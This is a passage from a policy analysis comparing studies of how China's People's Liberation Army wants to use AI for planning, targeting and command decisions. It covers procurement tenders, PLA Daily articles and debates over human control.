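The request for "programmatic planning" comes closest to software that drafts a commander's courses of action, but the phrase could also mean choosing among prepared plans. The researchers don't count the requests by task, because many are vague or cover several tasks at once, so the number of requests for planning software is unknown.

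Several of the strategic systems would collect news, social media posts and business data to forecast unrest or political tension. *China's AI Arsenal* warns that a rival could confuse such a system by flooding social media with false signals, which might cause unintended escalation.

American doctrine divides targeting into finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, selecting the weapon and timing, engaging it and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's requests for targeting software cover the first three steps, and a few cover damage assessment. This fits the view that the PLA wants software to inform the decision to strike. But the choice of weapon and the attack itself are probably more sensitive, so the PLA may buy software for those steps in secret.

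The study reports no request that either requires or rules out an officer's approval, and it doesn't mention any search for such requirements. A few requests do address the human role. One is for reinforcement learning software that can take feedback on scheduling by a "human or agent", so it apparently has to work with either. In network defense, the PLA asked for displays that would help human operators make better decisions, but also for software that would act automatically against a vulnerability.

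A software tender that doesn't require human approval is weak evidence that the PLA wants the software to act alone. A tender for rifles doesn't normally specify who may give the order to fire, because the army's regulations cover that. The PLA could likewise buy a planning program first and write the rules for its use later.

The requests also give only a partial view of what the PLA wants from CETC. Many were aimed at companies that had not traditionally supplied the PLA. Most had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and the researchers think many were for prototypes. None was for a major weapons system. The PLA presumably orders large command systems from established suppliers like the 28th Institute through other channels, some of them secret.

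Outsiders can't easily check the study, because the documents are no longer online and the researchers withheld specific citations due to their sensitivity. The requests also don't show which products worked or entered service, or why the PLA wants decision aids. The study's endnote for the claim about distrust of officers cites only an earlier article by Bresnick, from December 2024. A buyer is unlikely to call its officers incompetent in a public tender, so the evidence for that motive has to come from elsewhere.

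### Software that assists commanders

Articles in the *PLA Daily* offer good support for the view that the PLA wants AI to assist its commanders. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Takagi, a colonel on Japan's Joint Staff, examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper published in 2023. He found that 132 of them (36%) discussed military AI. Forty dealt with decision-making, 27 with unmanned weapons, 14 with influencing people's minds and ten with situational awareness.

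Many of these writers expected AI to speed up commanders' decisions. Some wanted it to estimate whether a commander's chosen actions would succeed and suggest changes to risky ones. But some argued that current AI can't replace people and should instead help them create, simulate and improve plans. Others warned about weapons that escape control, biased training data and battles that move faster than political leaders can decide. At least one article called for keeping a human in the loop because AI has no ethics or empathy.

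The technical journals also offer evidence that the PLA doesn't plan to bypass its officers. Wang and colleagues describe proposals to give officers standard courses in AI and to present a program's options in ways that make good choices easier. They also cite Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College, who argues that a model can't take responsibility and that success depends on the quality of its users. The PLA would have less reason to train officers to use AI if it planned to bypass them.

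Takagi's own evidence provides the best objection to this reading. Some of the newspaper's writers expect AI to take over command in three phases:

- AI improves human decisions, for example by answering a commander's questions about similar wars in history.
- AI handles all of the planning. The commander provides guidance, and a language model writes the reconnaissance plan, the fire plan or the whole operational plan.
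- AI runs the process from planning through combat and dominates battlefield decisions.

These writers see assistance as only the first phase. They point out that AI has outscored more than 90% of candidates on the US bar exam, and they think it could similarly surpass most commanders. They also cite AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games, as a sign that AI could predict future wars without studying past ones. Neither comparison is convincing, because a bar exam has a marking scheme and no opponent, and AlphaZero was given the exact rules of every game it played.

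Supporters of the assistance view can reply that forecasting something is different from planning it. Some of the newspaper's writers thought that learning at the speed of battle would require quantum computers. Others expected people to remain in charge until the "technological singularity", the hypothetical point when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. But better technology would weaken these arguments for human command, along with most of the Chinese objections to unreliable AI, while leaving intact the argument that only a person can bear responsibility.

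Takagi concludes that the PLA is betting on AI despite knowing the dangers. It hopes that AI will create new forms of war in which today's problems no longer matter, much as cars ended London's problem with horse manure. PLA writers often express this ambition with the slogan that first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them. Takagi's work is therefore stronger evidence of Chinese caution about present systems than of any lasting commitment to keep AI in an assisting role.

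### A contest between command systems

*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) used Chinese government plans, media reports and technical papers to set a baseline for later research. In *Artificial intelligence in China's revolution in military affairs* (2021), Kania argued that the PLA wants to overtake the US military and would probably use new technologies differently because of its distinct strategic culture and organization. According to Kania's 2025 study, *Command Confrontation*, PLA theorists expect Chinese forces to attack the enemy's command networks from the start of a war while keeping their own networks working.

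At the bridge, for example, the brigade could jam the headquarters responsible for sending enemy reinforcements. AI might help identify that headquarters among dozens of transmitters. It might also reroute the brigade's orders when the enemy jams its communications in return.

The best argument for this reading is the history of the PLA's work on automated command, which Kania traces to 1973, when Premier Zhou Enlai approved a pilot project in the missile force. The PLA expanded the work in 1978 and later studied how American and NATO forces used networks in the Gulf War and Kosovo. Its early systems had trouble sharing information across the services, so in the 2000s it introduced an integrated command platform. In 2024 it created an Information Support Force to run and develop its networks. Distrust of officers may have made AI more attractive, but it can't explain why the effort began,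 42 years before the PLA's leaders started complaining about the "five incapables".

Stokes (2024) describes the same theory of war in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, reporting that Chinese scholars speak of "systems confrontation", which a force wins by destroying the enemy's system. The purchase requests fit this idea because they include tools for interfering with satellite communications and resisting jamming.

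From the PLA's expectation of a contest between systems alone, an analyst can't infer whether officers or software will make a given decision, such as whether to cross a river at a ford or a bridge. The need to act before the enemy could justify letting software decide on its own. It could also justify giving frontline officers more freedom, because a headquarters that has lost its communications can't direct them.

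If the PLA is as pragmatic about human control as Kania believes, software will probably take over the decisions it proves able to make faster and well enough, and officers will keep the others. The emphasis on resilience in her account is also a reason not to rely on a single "battle brain", which would be the enemy's most valuable target. A force that expects to lose its main headquarters needs backup systems and officers who can fight without them.

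### Ambition ahead of capability

Lee reported in *Overtaking on the Curve?* (2023) that most Chinese analysts and many foreign ones seemed to think the PLA was a long way from fielding what its writers describe. Bassler and Noon, in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (2021), quoted one Chinese author who predicted that *Star Wars* would "become a reality". They considered such writings useful for understanding the PLA's ambitions, but not authoritative.

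More recently, the RAND team looked for AI that speeds up the decision loop and found only conceptual discussion, with no concrete applications or published results. Yet the PLA's army, navy and air force have all reported that local units use AI to manage warehouses, and Chinese media have published many stories about AI in training. Because the PLA does publicize some of its working AI, the lack of reports on AI for decisions is more informative than a general lack of evidence would be.

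Secrecy could explain part of the contrast, since an army has more reason to hide how it makes decisions than how it stores spare parts. The PLA displayed unmanned "intelligent" forces at its September 2025 parade, so it doesn't hide all of its combat technology, but planning software is harder to display than drones. The lack of published results is moderate evidence that the PLA isn't using such software widely, and weaker evidence that it has no working prototypes.

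To get around the secrecy, Nouwens suggests watching civilian decision-making software in China as a proxy for military progress. This could show whether Chinese engineers have solved the general technical problems. It would be a less reliable guide to how military systems would perform in war, because a company's planning software rarely faces an opponent who destroys its sensors and feeds it false reports.

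The RAND researchers also have a technical reason for doubt. They think existing AI is well suited to finding and classifying targets, but tactical decisions may require robust "world models", which represent physical reality, cause and effect, and risk. They judged that AI lacked these in late 2025, though that assessment could soon be out of date.

*China's AI Arsenal* offers a more alarming view, that the PLA "is delivering" on its ambitions. But the examples it then gives are drone swarms and robots, and the article also lists difficulties with combat data and with using new systems in combat. The PLA could be making rapid progress with drones while its planning software remains experimental.

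### Why the analysts disagree

The disagreement comes partly from the material. The table shows what the main studies used and how each choice may have affected the result.

| Study | Material | Period | Probable slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bresnick (2024) | 59 journal articles on obstacles to military AI | 2020–2022 | Towards doubts |
| Takagi (2025) | About 370 *PLA Daily* articles | 2023 | Towards official views |
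| Probasco and colleagues (2026) | More than 9,000 purchase documents | 2023–2024 | Towards small, new projects |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | More than 100 journal articles, plus statements and news | January 2024 to July 2025 | Towards technical methods |
| Kania (2025) | Official statements, newspapers, journals and company displays | 1970s to 2025 | Towards announced plans |

Careful analysts can reach opposite findings depending on which Chinese texts they read and how they search for them. Takagi found *PLA Daily* writers warning about runaway weapons and unintended escalation, and Bresnick found similar worries in journals. The RAND team found that PLA publications paid little attention to uncontrolled AI or escalation. The difference in source material is a more likely explanation than a decline in PLA concern after 2023. Escalation can come up in an essay on the future of war,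 but it usually doesn't in an engineering paper on how drones divide up their targets. Bresnick's search terms also favored articles on the subject.

The analysts are also discussing different levels of command. Nouwens's comment about disloyalty concerns the PLA's highest ranks, whereas many of the purchase requests are for tools to help tactical headquarters find and track targets. Xi could distrust his generals and still want battalion commanders to have good advice, and that distrust might even make him want better software for the battalions.

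Translation adds uncertainty. The Chinese word 目标 can mean a target or an object, so a request for "target detection" in space could concern a weapon or a telescope. Probasco and colleagues point this out and say they included doubtful cases. This was a reasonable way to avoid missing anything, but it could make the PLA's interest in attacking satellites look greater than it is.

The word "decision" is even harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues quote Gao and Chen, from an air defense brigade of the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, who propose that a headquarters publish a live list of targets, as a taxi app lists passengers. A "decision-support system" would then compare the available weapons, assign the strikes and "autonomously" close the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to destroying it. The Chinese term (辅助决策系统) means a decision aid, but the proposed software would do much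 more than advise.

An analyst could accurately quote the term as evidence that the PLA wants AI to assist, or "autonomously" as evidence that it wants AI to decide. People might still choose the targets and set the limits while software matches each target with a weapon. The quoted passage doesn't specify who compiles the target list or whether an officer approves each strike, so it doesn't show which interpretation is correct.

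In 2024 Bresnick stressed obstacles and Chinese doubts, but by March 2026 he and his co-authors were describing rapid experimentation across the whole force. Improvements in Chinese AI over that period could justify part of the change. He had also changed his sources from journals to purchase requests, and researchers writing about obstacles naturally sound more doubtful than a buyer listing what it wants.

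Takagi, by contrast, has become more cautious about military AI. In *Can China Build a World-Class Military Using Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), also published by the Hudson Institute, Takagi called the changes from AI "unprecedented" because earlier weapons had strengthened muscles, eyes and ears, while AI strengthens the brain. In the 2025 article, Takagi warns that no single technology decides wars and compares excessive faith in AI with the 1920s theory that bombing alone could force an enemy to surrender. But Takagi also notes that Germany worked out its theory of tank warfare while tanks were still primitive, so an army can benefit from planning for technology it doesn't yet have.

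Most of these interpretations are compatible. A program that recommends where to ford a river could assist a good commander or compensate for a bad one, and both uses may help the PLA win a contest between command systems. The PLA could also have all of these aims while still being years from achieving them.

These analysts' readings conflict mainly over what happens when an officer rejects the program's advice. If the leadership wants AI because it distrusts its officers, it will probably make them justify a refusal to their superiors, or let the program's plan go ahead. If it wants AI to assist them, a commander should be able to refuse without penalty. None of the analysts cites a PLA regulation or exercise that shows which would happen.
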